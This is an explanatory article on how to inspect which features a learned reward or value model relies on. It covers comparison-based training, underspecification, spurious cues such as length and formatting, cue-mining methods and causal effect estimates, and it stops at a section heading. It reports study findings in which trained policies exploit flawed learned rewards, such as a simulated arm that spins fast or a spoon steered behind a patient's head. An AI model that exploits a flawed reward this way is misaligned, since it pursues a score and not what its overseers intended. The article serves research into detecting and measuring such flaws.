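# Inspecting which features a value model relies on, and what that shows about options no human has rated

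## What a value model learns from rated options, and what the ratings leave open

A value model is a learned function that gives an option a number meant to reflect how good it is. The option might be a chatbot's answer, a summary of an article or the path of a robot arm. Developers build value models because human judgement is slow. People rate thousands of options, a training procedure fits a function to their ratings, and the function can then score millions of options that nobody will look at. The most common kind is the reward model, which learns from human ratings or comparisons. Developers use it to train another model, called the policy, or to select from the policy's outputs. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces the method from game playing and robotics in 2017 through text summarisation to today's language models.

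Most options a value model scores have therefore never been rated by a human. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike and colleagues wanted a reward model to be accurate even in situations the policy had never visited, but noted that machine-learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs like those they were trained on. Inspecting a value model means finding out which features of an option drive its score, in the hope of telling where the score will be reliable and where it won't. How much there is to find out depends on what the ratings already determine.

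### From comparisons to a single score

A reward model for text usually starts as an ordinary language model. The language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, layer by layer, a long list of numbers for each token, called hidden activations. A final layer normally turns these into probabilities for the next token. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI removed that final layer and trained the rest to take in a prompt and a response and output one number.

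The linear head produces this number. In the default design that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, the head reads the hidden activations at the last token, after the network has processed the whole prompt and answer. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The head is tiny compared with the rest of the network. For Gemma-2B-IT, a small open model from Google, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) gives the head's size as 2048 × 1, meaning it takes in 2,048 numbers and outputs one.

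People are bad at giving answers consistent marks out of ten, so the training data normally consists of comparisons. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links those choices to scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is the reward model's score. In words: take the score of A, subtract the score of B, and squash the difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 2 points gives A about an 88% chance of being the rater's choice, and a lead of 6 points makes it nearly certain. Training then minimises, over all the rated pairs, the loss

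$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

which is small when the chosen answer already outscores the rejected one by a good margin and large when the order is wrong. A 2-point lead for the chosen answer costs about 0.13, and a 2-point lead for the rejected one costs about 2.13. The training procedure nudges the weights of the head, and usually those of the language model too, in whatever direction lowers the total.

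Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) explain in *Helping or Herding?*, adding any constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt therefore does not change the fit to the comparisons. A score of 4 has meaning only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

Not every reward model is scalar. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) also lists generative reward models, which write a critique in plain language, and semi-scalar ones. Other models score each step of a chain of reasoning. The scalar kind is the natural place to begin because it outputs one number, and we can directly examine what that number depends on.

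### Intended features, cues, and what the score depends on

Some properties of an answer ought to affect its score, because they bear on how good the answer is: whether it is true, whether it does what the user asked. These are intended features. Others merely go along with good ratings in the data. If careful raters tend to prefer correct answers, and correct answers in the data also tend to have a confident tone, then tone is a cue. It predicts the ratings without making any answer better. (Length and sycophancy are the cues that researchers have measured most.)

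A model can represent a feature without relying on it. It represents a feature if someone could work out the feature's value from the hidden activations. It relies on the feature if the score would change when the feature changed and everything else stayed the same. A reward model built on a language model will represent many features that its score ignores, because the language model picked up tone, topic, register and much else while learning to predict text, before it saw any ratings.

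The linear head makes the difference easy to see. Suppose the activations were just two numbers, one tracking benefit to the user and one tracking confident tone, and suppose the head had weights 2 and 0. Tone would be perfectly legible in the activations and would have no effect whatever on the score. Yet if benefit and tone rose and fell together in the data, the score would also correlate perfectly with tone. Neither finding the feature inside the network nor finding that it tracks the score is enough to establish reliance. (In a real network things are messier, since a feature can act on the score through later layers without lying along the head's weights.)

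### A worked example

Take that two-number model and leave the weights open:

$$\text{score} = w_1 \times \text{benefit} + w_2 \times \text{confident tone}$$

Suppose the two features always differ by the same amount in a rated pair, so that an answer with one more unit of benefit than the other also has one more unit of confident tone. Suppose also that raters choose the better answer in such a pair 88% of the time. The gap in score is $w_1 + w_2$, and under the Bradley-Terry formula, 88% corresponds to a gap of 2. The ratings therefore establish only that $w_1 + w_2 = 2$.

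Nobody has rated answers that are mildly harmful and very confident in tone, such as one with a benefit of −1 and a tone of +3. The last column of the table compares this answer with a neutral one, which has zero for both features and so scores zero under every rule.

| Weights on (benefit, tone) | Score gap in a rated pair | Predicted choice of the better answer | Score of the unrated answer | Predicted chance that it beats the neutral answer |
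|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 88% | −2 | 12% |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 88% | +2 | 88% |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 88% | +6 | 99.8% |

The three rules are indistinguishable on the rated pairs, but they differ on whether the harmful answer is worse than nothing or almost certainly better. Collecting a million more pairs of the same sort would determine the sum of the weights very precisely, but not how that sum is divided between them. Testing on held-out pairs doesn't help either, since those pairs come from the same source and have the same pattern. There is also little margin for error, because along the line $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ the unrated answer scores $4w_2 - 2$, which is positive whenever tone carries more than a quarter of the total weight.

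How the model is trained determines which of the many rules it learns. In this example, each step of gradient descent (the standard training procedure, which adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss) changes both weights by the same amount, so their difference never changes. Training that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), while training that starts at (−1, 1) ends at (0, 2). The starting weights, which in practice are random, therefore determine how the model scores the confident harmful answer. A penalty on large weights, another common part of training, would favour (1, 1), but for reasons that also have little to do with benefit.

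One new kind of pair would distinguish the three rules. If raters compared the neutral answer with one that had one unit more benefit and a tone one unit less confident, the rules would predict score gaps of 2, 0 and −2. The existing ratings leave the question open because they don't include such pairs, and adding them could resolve it. But someone would first have to think of tone, then find or write answers in which it varies separately from benefit.

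### Correlations short of perfect

Real features are seldom this tightly correlated. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat the problem as causal inference. One of their conditions for learning the right rule is that every combination of the relevant features has a nonzero chance of appearing in the data. If two features are perfectly correlated, nobody can separate their effects. If the correlation is strong but imperfect, the right rule can be learned in principle, but learning it may take a huge amount of data.

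They tested the second case on UltraFeedback, a public collection of scored chatbot answers. They defined a true reward that was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, generated preferences from it, and built training sets that differed in how strongly the two features were correlated. Then they tested each reward model on new pairs from the same distribution and on pairs in which the correlation was negative. With no correlation in training, accuracy was 69.3% on the same-distribution pairs and 64.5% on the negative-correlation pairs. With a correlation of 0.9, accuracy was only slightly lower on the same-distribution pairs, at 67.6%, but fell to 57.8% on the negative-correlation pairs, closer to the 50% expected from guessing. The two features have a correlation of 0.63 across UltraFeedback, so a strong correlation in training data is realistic.

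Both features in that experiment are good things to reward, so a model can go wrong on unfamiliar data by giving two intended features the wrong relative weights, without relying on any unintended cue. The effect sizes warrant some caution because even the uncorrelated training set left a gap of nearly five points, which the correlation cannot explain, and the preferences came from a formula rather than from people.

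### Robots that spin

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is an early systematic study of what happens when a system acts on the wrong rule. The team worked with simulated robots. In Reacher, an arm has to move its tip to a target. In Feeding, it has to bring a spoon of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it has to scratch a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a known true reward, which the team used to generate comparisons automatically and later to check the results.

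The researchers added varying amounts of random movement to an expert policy to produce attempts ranging from good to bad, then labelled pairs of attempts by their true reward. They trained a small neural network on 52,326 of these pairs as the reward model. They then trained a new policy to score highly on the learned reward and compared it with a policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Learned reward: policy trained on it / policy trained on the true reward | True reward: same two policies | Success rate: same two policies |
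|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

In the third column, the learned reward is higher for the new policy than for the competent policy in all three tasks. This rules out failed training as the explanation for the new policy's bad behaviour, because failed training would have given it a lower learned reward than the competent policy.

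In Reacher, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast. The reward model's input included distractor features, which had no bearing on the true reward, and one of these was the arm's angular velocity. In the training data, states with high velocity had a slightly higher reward on average, and the model learned to reward speed slightly. Because velocity could grow without limit, this small effect was enough to produce the spinning. Removing the distractors improved the policy drastically, and the policy got worse almost in proportion to the number left in.

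In Feeding, the same remedy achieved little because the problem was an intended feature in the wrong form. The true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the learned reward depended on the signed difference, so positions further along scored higher. Nearly all the training attempts approached the mouth from the front, where the two quantities agree. They differ behind the patient's head, and optimizing the learned reward sent the spoon there. Someone who only sorted the features into intended ones and cues would have missed this.

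Noise in the comparisons made the resulting policies worse, sometimes without lowering the reward model's test accuracy. Tien and colleagues simulated raters who made occasional errors of judgement, discounted earlier events, skipped pairs in which both attempts were poor, or flipped one answer in ten at random. Reward models trained on two of these raters were at least as accurate on test data as one trained on a perfect rater, but produced far worse policies. One of the two raters mislabelled only about 3% of pairs. Elsewhere in the study, models with 99.5% validation accuracy did worse than models with 98.5%. A larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the situations in the training data (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the situations its policy went on to visit (0.707 against 0.598).

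Learned rewards do not always fail like this. On another task, Half Cheetah, the true reward depends essentially on forward speed alone, and the reward learned from each of the two larger datasets roughly matched it. Because the networks were small and the raters were simulated, the results are weak evidence of how often reward models for language go wrong. They do show that a learned reward can have test accuracy in the high nineties and still be badly wrong outside the test data.

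Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) followed this up in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* with six small grid-world tasks that have misleading correlations built in. They also tested a method that chooses the attempts whose ranking would most reduce the model's uncertainty. The method had a higher average return than the alternatives on most of the tasks, though with five runs per task they call the statistical evidence not particularly strong.

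### Equal on the test set, different elsewhere

The worked example suggests that an arbitrary starting point can determine how a model handles unfamiliar inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that this happens in practice. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

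Their simplest case has the same algebra as the toy model. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus one over the average duration of infection. Early case counts determine only this growth rate, and many pairs of transmission rate and duration produce the same growth rate. Forecasts from two such pairs fit the early data identically but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

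For larger models, the researchers trained the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, and then ran stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs designed to bring out a particular difference in behaviour. Fifty copies of a standard image classifier had 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. A test of the language model BERT came closer to measuring which features a model relies on. The researchers trained 100 versions to judge how similar two sentences are, and all of them matched human judgements about equally well (correlations between 0.87 and 0.90). Then they swapped professions for "a man" or "a woman" and measured how closely each model's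 gender associations followed US employment statistics. That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so how much a model relied on a stereotype depended on the seed.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from another failure, in which the misleading feature improves accuracy on the training distribution. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Every well-trained copy would have that fault. Similarly, if a reward model's raters themselves favor confident prose, the rule that best fits their ratings includes tone, and retraining with a new seed won't remove it.

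Reward models for language show the seed effect too. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size by fine-tuning each of five separately pretrained language models five times. On the two tasks with human comparisons, the standard deviation of held-out accuracy was less than one percentage point at every size. But when two reward models built on different pretrained models scored the same 16 candidate answers, they gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time. Using larger models did not eliminate this disagreement.

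One easy check is therefore to train several reward models and distrust the scores on which they disagree. Disagreement reveals some errors, but agreement is much weaker evidence that a score is right. Eisenstein and colleagues found wordy, unresponsive answers that every model in a group rated highly because all the models had the same fault. They also found that reward models sharing a pretrained base were too similar for comparisons between them to reveal their mistakes. Disagreement among ten heads on one shared base, as in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, may therefore well understate how far the rival rules diverge.

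Sometimes the problem is the limited range of the training data rather than a correlation between features. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022) describes a model that classified summaries as faithful or unfaithful to their articles with 79% accuracy. The shortest summary in its training data had seven tokens, so testing on similar data could not have shown how it would classify a three-token summary.

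### Why look inside

One response is to collect better ratings. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend controlling features deliberately instead of gathering whatever comparisons users happen to produce, and in the toy example one well-chosen kind of pair was enough. But this works only for features that someone has thought to separate, and only where people can judge the resulting options. When the value model is meant to score options that humans can't or won't rate, the comparison that would separate the features may never be available.

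The rival rules differ in their mechanism, which can be inspected. In the toy model, an inspector could print the two weights and see whether they were (2, 0) or (0, 2), even though no rated pair distinguishes the two. The head of a real reward model is just as easy to print, but its 2,048 weights are unlabeled, and they multiply activations that the rest of the network has computed in ways nobody designed.

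Inspection can still reveal faults that test accuracy misses. Tien and colleagues computed how the learned reward in Feeding would respond to a small change in each input. A correct reward would have started falling once the spoon passed the head, but theirs kept rising, despite 97.6% test accuracy. They had a large advantage, though, because they knew the true reward and had already watched the robot go wrong. An inspector who has neither advantage must decide beforehand which features to look for.

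## Deciding which features should count and finding the cues nobody listed

An inspection starts with a written list of the intended features, the suspected cues, and the change in score that each rival rule predicts when an intended feature appears without a suspected cue, or the cue without the feature. The list does little good without these predictions, because an inspector who has already seen the scores can explain almost any of them by choosing whichever feature fits.

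Suppose the intended feature is useful information and the suspected cue is length. The three rules below give these features the same weights that benefit and confident tone had in the earlier example.

| Change to the answer | Information | Length | Rule (2, 0) | Rule (1, 1) | Rule (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a useful fact | +1 | +1 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Add a sentence that repeats an earlier one | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
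| Replace a repeated sentence with a useful fact | +1 | 0 | +2 | +1 | 0 |

An inspector who noted only "check for length bias" might lengthen some answers by adding facts, see the scores rise, and report a length bias that isn't there. All three rules predict the higher scores, and only the second and third changes distinguish between the rules.

A developer also has to decide which features belong in the intended column. Gehrmann points out that a reward model has to judge, for example, whether the policy correctly refused a request, and that the right judgment depends on the application and the developer's policies. Ratings can't settle this, because a developer may train on datasets whose raters want opposite things. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven public preference datasets. On LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbot answers,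 refusing the user's request lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset of paid ratings, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points.

### A causal definition of what should count

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, give the partition a formal definition. Their training method, Crome, divides the attributes of an answer $A$ to a query $Q$ into causal attributes $C(A)$, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious attributes $SP(A)$, such as length and formatting. These correspond to intended features and cues. The true reward $R^*$ depends only on the causal ones:

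$$R^*(Q,A) = f^*(Q, C(A)), \qquad \text{so} \qquad R^* \perp SP(A) \mid Q, C(A)$$

The second expression means that anyone who knows the query and the causal attributes learns nothing more about the answer's quality from its length or formatting. Length may still correlate with quality across a dataset. The formula also includes the query, so an attribute can matter for one question and not for another.

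Along with this definition, Srivastava and colleagues assume that if a different generator wrote the answers or a different rater scored them, the relation between the causal attributes and the reward would stay the same, while correlations involving spurious attributes might change.

This definition is practical because Crome needs a list of only the causal attributes, which are few, and not of the spurious ones, which are numerous and largely unknown. A language model proposes the causal attributes and rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one attribute at a time. Crome also pairs existing answers with an unrelated question and trains the reward model to treat them as tied, since neither answers the question. On RewardBench, a public test of reward models, Crome improved average accuracy by up to 5.4%, which suggests that a good list of intended features can protect against some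 cues that nobody has named. But leaving an attribute such as politeness off the list can do harm, because the model may then learn to treat an abusive off-topic answer and a polite one as tied, which most developers would not want.

The stability assumption is harder to use as a test for sorting features. Raters on LMArena and raters of HH-RLHF disagree about refusals, even though safety is presumably an intended feature. Some of the disagreement may come from the different prompts in the two datasets, which the formula allows for. But if the raters have different standards, the relation between safety and reward changes with the raters, and it is stable only after someone has settled on one standard.

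A spurious cue can also be stable across datasets. Movva and colleagues found that structured formatting, such as lists in place of prose paragraphs, consistently predicted preferences across datasets, although an estimated 18% of raters in the Community Alignment dataset prefer paragraphs to lists. Srivastava and colleagues give formatting as an example of a spurious feature, but under the stability test it looks like an intended one. If nearly everyone who rates answers shares a bias, repeating the process with new raters will reproduce it.

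### Features that carry some information

Length is the standard example of a cue, but removing its influence entirely is seldom the right goal. Making an answer clearer often changes its length, as Srivastava and colleagues note, and adding a missing step to an explanation nearly always does. The definition gives length no weight once the causal attributes are known, but a reward model has to estimate those attributes from the text. When its estimate is imperfect, length is additional evidence.

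A small calculation shows how much. Let the information $I$ in an answer vary around zero with variance 1. The network has an internal estimate $E$, equal to $I$ plus an error with variance $s^2$. The length $L$ equals $I$ plus padding with variance $p^2$. If everything is normally distributed and the error and padding are independent of each other and of $I$, the most accurate estimate of $I$ is

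$$\hat{I} = \frac{E/s^2 + L/p^2}{1 + 1/s^2 + 1/p^2}$$

With $s^2 = 0.5$ and $p^2 = 1$ this gives $0.5E + 0.25L$. A model that ignored length would predict quality less well, so the weight on length is not a defect here. As the internal estimate improves and $s^2$ shrinks, the best weight on length falls towards zero.

The best weight on length also depends on how much padding the answers contain. If a policy starts to pad its answers so that $p^2$ rises to 4, the best weight falls to about 0.08, but the value model still uses 0.25, which was right for the rated answers. An answer with four units of padding and no more information than average then gains a full point, as much as an unpadded answer gains on average from 1.33 extra units of information.

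When a feature is only partly informative, the inspector has to write down when it should count. For length, the score should rise when the extra words add something useful, and otherwise stay level or fall.

Movva and colleagues describe two less familiar cases. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 14 points. Raters may have been right to mark down answers that dodged a question the chatbot could have answered, but a reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalise all uncertainty, including honest uncertainty. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered the predicted win rate by 34 points. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, the cause seemed to be that sustainability had nothing to do with the prompts. Political hostility is an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the raters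 described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. An inspector who demanded that sustainability have no effect would miss the difference between mentioning it to someone planning a beach holiday and to someone asking about recycling.

### Mining the ratings for cues

The list so far contains only features someone has thought of. One way to extend it is to search the rated data for features that predict which answer won. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this kind of search, for text classifiers and also for preference data.

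1. A language model reads small batches of examples with the labels removed and proposes surface patterns that seem to recur. For each one it writes a description and a one-line program that returns true or false for any text.
2. The pipeline removes duplicates. It runs each program on the examples, and a second language model checks whether the results match the description. The first model rewrites programs that fail, and the pipeline discards any that still don't work.
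3. The pipeline removes duplicates again, this time merging patterns that have similar descriptions and also fire on mostly the same examples.
4. It splits the labelled data in two. On the first part, it tests whether each pattern goes along with a particular label, corrects for the large number of tests, and drops patterns that are weak or rare. The survivors have to pass again on the second part.
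5. It filters out patterns so common within a label that they may simply define it, along with patterns that predict the label poorly. From each group of overlapping patterns it keeps the best, and it returns the top-scoring ones.

This reduced 625 proposals to 10 on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

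Step 4 measures the strength of an association with an odds ratio. Suppose raters rejected 80 of 100 answers with a bulleted list and half of the answers without one. The odds of rejection are 4 to 1 with a list and 1 to 1 without, so the odds ratio is 4. A ratio of 1 would mean no association.

Ravuru and Srivastava ran these steps separately on the six subsets of RewardBench 2, a more recent test for reward models. In the Safety subset, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161 and a precision of 1.00, so essentially every answer with that pattern fell on the same side of the comparison. Length had an odds ratio of 2.0 in Ties, a subset built to be neutral between labels. Markdown headers were the main pattern in Factuality, and a teacherly opening phrase stood out in Math. Nine of the ten top patterns in Focus involved features such as length and formatting, which a search over individual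 words would have missed. In Precise_IF, which tests whether answers follow exact instructions, none of 95 candidates was significant. Ravuru and Srivastava say this could mean that the subset has no surface cues or that it has cues their programs can't express.

This analysis did not use a reward model, so the results show which patterns a model could exploit in those comparisons, but not whether any model does. Because RewardBench 2 is a test set, the patterns are mainly a reason to be cautious about its scores. A reward model might do well on Safety, for example, by recognising the phrasing of an apology.

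The classifier experiments show that the cues most strongly associated with a label are not always the ones a model relies on most. Ravuru and Srivastava trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI and tested their reliance on each of the ten patterns by rewriting sentences to remove it. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six, though both learned from the same data. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, had no statistically significant effect on either model, while word overlap between the two sentences, with a ratio of only 3.49, had the largest effect. Odds ratios would therefore have been a poor guide to which cue to test first. This does not necessarily mean that the models ignored the pattern with the highest ratio. Removing it still lowered the predicted probability of the associated label by an average of 7.4 points, as much as removing some patterns whose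 effects were significant. It occurred in just 1% of the contradictory pairs, so there may have been too few examples to reach significance.

The statistics also can't show which patterns are intended features and which are cues. In film reviews, the procedure picked out words like "awful" and "superb", which obviously do predict the verdict. In a dataset of toxic comments, it labelled insults such as "idiot" as spurious, although insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic. The apologetic refusals are similarly ambiguous, since refusing may be what the Safety subset ought to reward, with the apology as incidental wording. A person has to judge each pattern the search returns.

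### Describing the ratings in plain language

Confident tone would be hard for UNMASK to find, since no one-line program detects it reliably. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their method can't detect features of topic, style or meaning. Other methods use language models to describe such features. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) prompts a model to infer the preference behind choices in 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, and *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) compresses preference data into written principles, then has AI annotators evaluate them. The weakness of asking a language model for reasons is that it can produce a plausible one for nearly any choice.

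Movva and colleagues start from the differences between answers instead. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each difference using a dictionary of 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model then looks at five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description. A second model applies the description to held-out pairs, and Movva and colleagues discard any description that fails to match the feature's activity there. Only in the last step do they use the raters' choices, fitting

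$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

where $z_j$ is the activity of feature $j$ and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. The coefficient $\beta_j$ measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice between answers of equal length.

The steps before the last one are useful even without ratings, because they show which features differ between the two answers in a pair. Movva and colleagues call these measurable preferences. If both answers always share some property, ratings can't teach a model how to value it, however many are collected. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, the answers come from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers to each prompt with instructions to make their values diverse, and the answers differ more in content.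 A developer can check for features that don't differ within pairs before paying raters, and an inspector can use them to predict where the value model's behaviour probably comes from something other than the ratings.

Movva and colleagues caution that their features correlate with choices but may not cause them, though a model can learn a feature either way. To test how ratings affect a trained reward model, they took up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which one answer refused and the other was typically unsafe, and swapped the winner and the loser. A reward model trained on the original ratings had 8.9% accuracy on the Safety subset of RewardBench 2, far below the 25% expected from guessing. A model trained in the same way after the swap had 46.2%, with no clear loss on the other subsets, so those ratings affected what the model learned. It is less clear whether it learned to recognise danger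 or only to score refusals highly, because the wording of a refusal is a strong clue to the right answer in that subset.

### Searching the score for extremes

Data mining needs the training data, which developers of reward models often don't release. It also can't detect tendencies the model acquired before it was trained on ratings. The alternative is to search the scores themselves. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) does this exhaustively for single-token answers. Ten open reward models scored every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. The models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and nine of them were among the top twenty on RewardBench at the time.

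Two models from the same developer scored words quite differently. One put "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, with slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The other gave high scores to "freedom" and "opportunity", and its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some names for minority groups.

Christian and colleagues compared the models with volunteers on a website who choose between pairs of Wikipedia topics. The site had 1.8 million comparisons covering more than 7,000 topics. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the volunteers. Setting ties aside, this means two models put about 78% of pairs in the same order, and a model and the volunteers about 65%. The topic "Black people" ranked around 203rd with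 the volunteers and 6,591st on average with the models. The volunteers weren't a representative sample and could see pictures, so their ranking is a rough baseline, but that hardly explains a gap of more than 6,000 places.

The study found some cues that few inspectors would have listed. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. After controlling for whether a word was positive or negative, this effect was significant in five of the ten models for "greatest thing", two for "best thing" and eight for "worst thing". Christian and colleagues suspect that it comes from pretraining, when a language model learns to give common words higher probability. Some words, including noncommittal ones such as "depends", also scored well as both the best and the worst thing ever.

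Longer answers have too many possible token combinations to search exhaustively, so Christian and colleagues used an algorithm that starts with an arbitrary string and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. They ran it on the smallest model. Many of the highest-scoring strings were ungrammatical, and emojis were common. As an answer to the "greatest thing" question, "LOVE" on its own scored 4.56, while "LOVE" between pairs of asterisks, which mark bold text, scored 9.05. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap corresponds to a predicted probability of about 99% that raters would prefer the version with asterisks. This comparison is a by-product of the search and involves one word and one model, but it deserves more attention than Christian and colleagues give it because it gives an inspector something specific to test.

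Movva and colleagues doubt that findings from one-word answers extend to realistic prompts, and Christian and colleagues list the restriction to single tokens as a limitation. A low score for a group's name is also ambiguous, since the name may just be an odd reply to the question. The finding would be more serious if the same name lowered the score of a good paragraph. Still, nobody has rated most of these tokens as answers to anything, so the search examines scores for options unlike those in the ratings. The models' scores for these tokens differ considerably, even though all the models are near the top of the same leaderboard.

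Searching the scores has the opposite weakness to mining the data, because it finds things that a model really does but doesn't explain where they came from. Christian and colleagues suggest that names of minority groups score badly because they appear disproportionately in rejected answers. This is hard to verify because the developers documented their training data poorly. With the data, an inspector could count how often raters rejected answers containing those names.

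### Trying a search on cues already known

A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would have found a cue that was there. One way to estimate whether it would is to run it on data with known cues. On MNLI, UNMASK rediscovered the word-overlap and negation patterns that earlier researchers had identified by hand. The dataset of toxic comments was a harder test. Its creators had marked mentions of eight identity groups, since classifiers tend to treat such mentions as signs of toxicity. Without access to those marks, UNMASK recovered six of the eight. It missed "male" and "female", although its programs could easily express both cues. A simpler search for individual words that predict toxicity recovered none of the eight, because its top ten words were all insults.

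Movva and colleagues checked their method against explanations that some Community Alignment raters had written for their choices. The method never saw these explanations. For 60.4% of 5,000 pairs, the explanation matched at least one of the features active in that pair, compared with 33.3% for the same number of inactive features chosen at random. The method also found more than 1.5 times as many significant preferences as the earlier *Inverse Constitutional AI*, which missed the largest effect in the LMArena ratings, users' dislike of refusals.

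Another check is how well the listed features predict the choices. Movva and colleagues measured prediction on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their features scored 0.672 on average, and a reward model fine-tuned on the same data scored 0.766, so the features captured about two thirds of the improvement over guessing. The remaining third came from something in the answers that the list doesn't contain. It could be an unlisted cue or an intended feature that is hard to put into a short phrase. It is unlikely to be correctness, because Movva and colleagues had removed questions with objectively right answers, partly because embeddings probably don't encode whether an answer is correct. This kind of search would therefore probably miss correctness, which is the most important intended feature for a value model that has to judge factual claims or computer code.

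## Changing one feature at a time to measure its effect on the score

The easiest way to test a suspected cue is to sort existing answers by whether they have the feature, then compare the two groups' average scores. This requires no editing, but the result can be badly wrong. Suppose a value model gives one point to every long answer, none to short ones, and ignores everything else. In the audit distribution (the collection of options an inspector examines), 80% of the helpful answers are long, compared with 20% of the unhelpful ones. Helpful answers then average 0.8 points and unhelpful ones 0.2. An inspector would wrongly report that helpfulness adds 0.6 points to the score, even though the model ignores it.

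In *RATE* (2024), Reber, Richardson and colleagues start from a case like this and note that a policy trained on such a model would learn to write longer answers, which need not be more helpful. A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (2025) gives a familiar example: countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes, but national wealth influences both.

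A reward model's scores for each prompt contain an arbitrary constant, so averaging across prompts mixes these constants into the measured effect of a feature. If long answers are more common on prompts with a high constant, length will seem to raise the score even when it has no effect on any single prompt.

### The average treatment effect

To measure reliance, the inspector needs the change in score that comes from the feature alone. Statisticians call the average of this change the average treatment effect, or ATE. Write $W=1$ for an answer that has the feature and $W=0$ for one that lacks it. For each answer to a prompt $x$, imagine two versions, $y(1)$ with the feature and $y(0)$ without it, that are otherwise identical. Then

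$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x, y(1)) - r(x, y(0))\,\big]$$

where $r$ is the value model's score. Both scores in each difference belong to the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant cancels. In the opening example, making an answer helpful without changing its length would leave its score alone, and the ATE would correctly be zero.

The ATE averages over two groups of answers that may respond quite differently. The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) covers only answers that already have the feature, and the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) only those that lack it:

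$$\text{ATT} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y(1)) - r(x,y(0)) \mid W=1\big], \qquad \text{ATU} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y(1)) - r(x,y(0)) \mid W=0\big]$$

Suppose adding a bulleted list raises a model's score for a recipe by one point and lowers its score for a message of condolence by one point. If half the audit distribution is recipes with lists and half is condolences without them, the average effect of a list is +1 for the texts that have one (the ATT), −1 for the texts that don't (the ATU) and zero overall (the ATE). Reporting only the ATE would suggest that lists don't affect the score.

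Whether the ATT or the ATU matters more depends on what the inspector is worried about. The ATT is the right quantity for checking whether answers that already score well do so because of the feature, for instance when a developer has used the value model to select answers and suspects that some were selected for their confident tone. The ATU is the better guide to how further training may change the policy, because it estimates how much the policy would gain in score by adding the feature to answers that don't yet have it.

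### Why one rewrite is not enough

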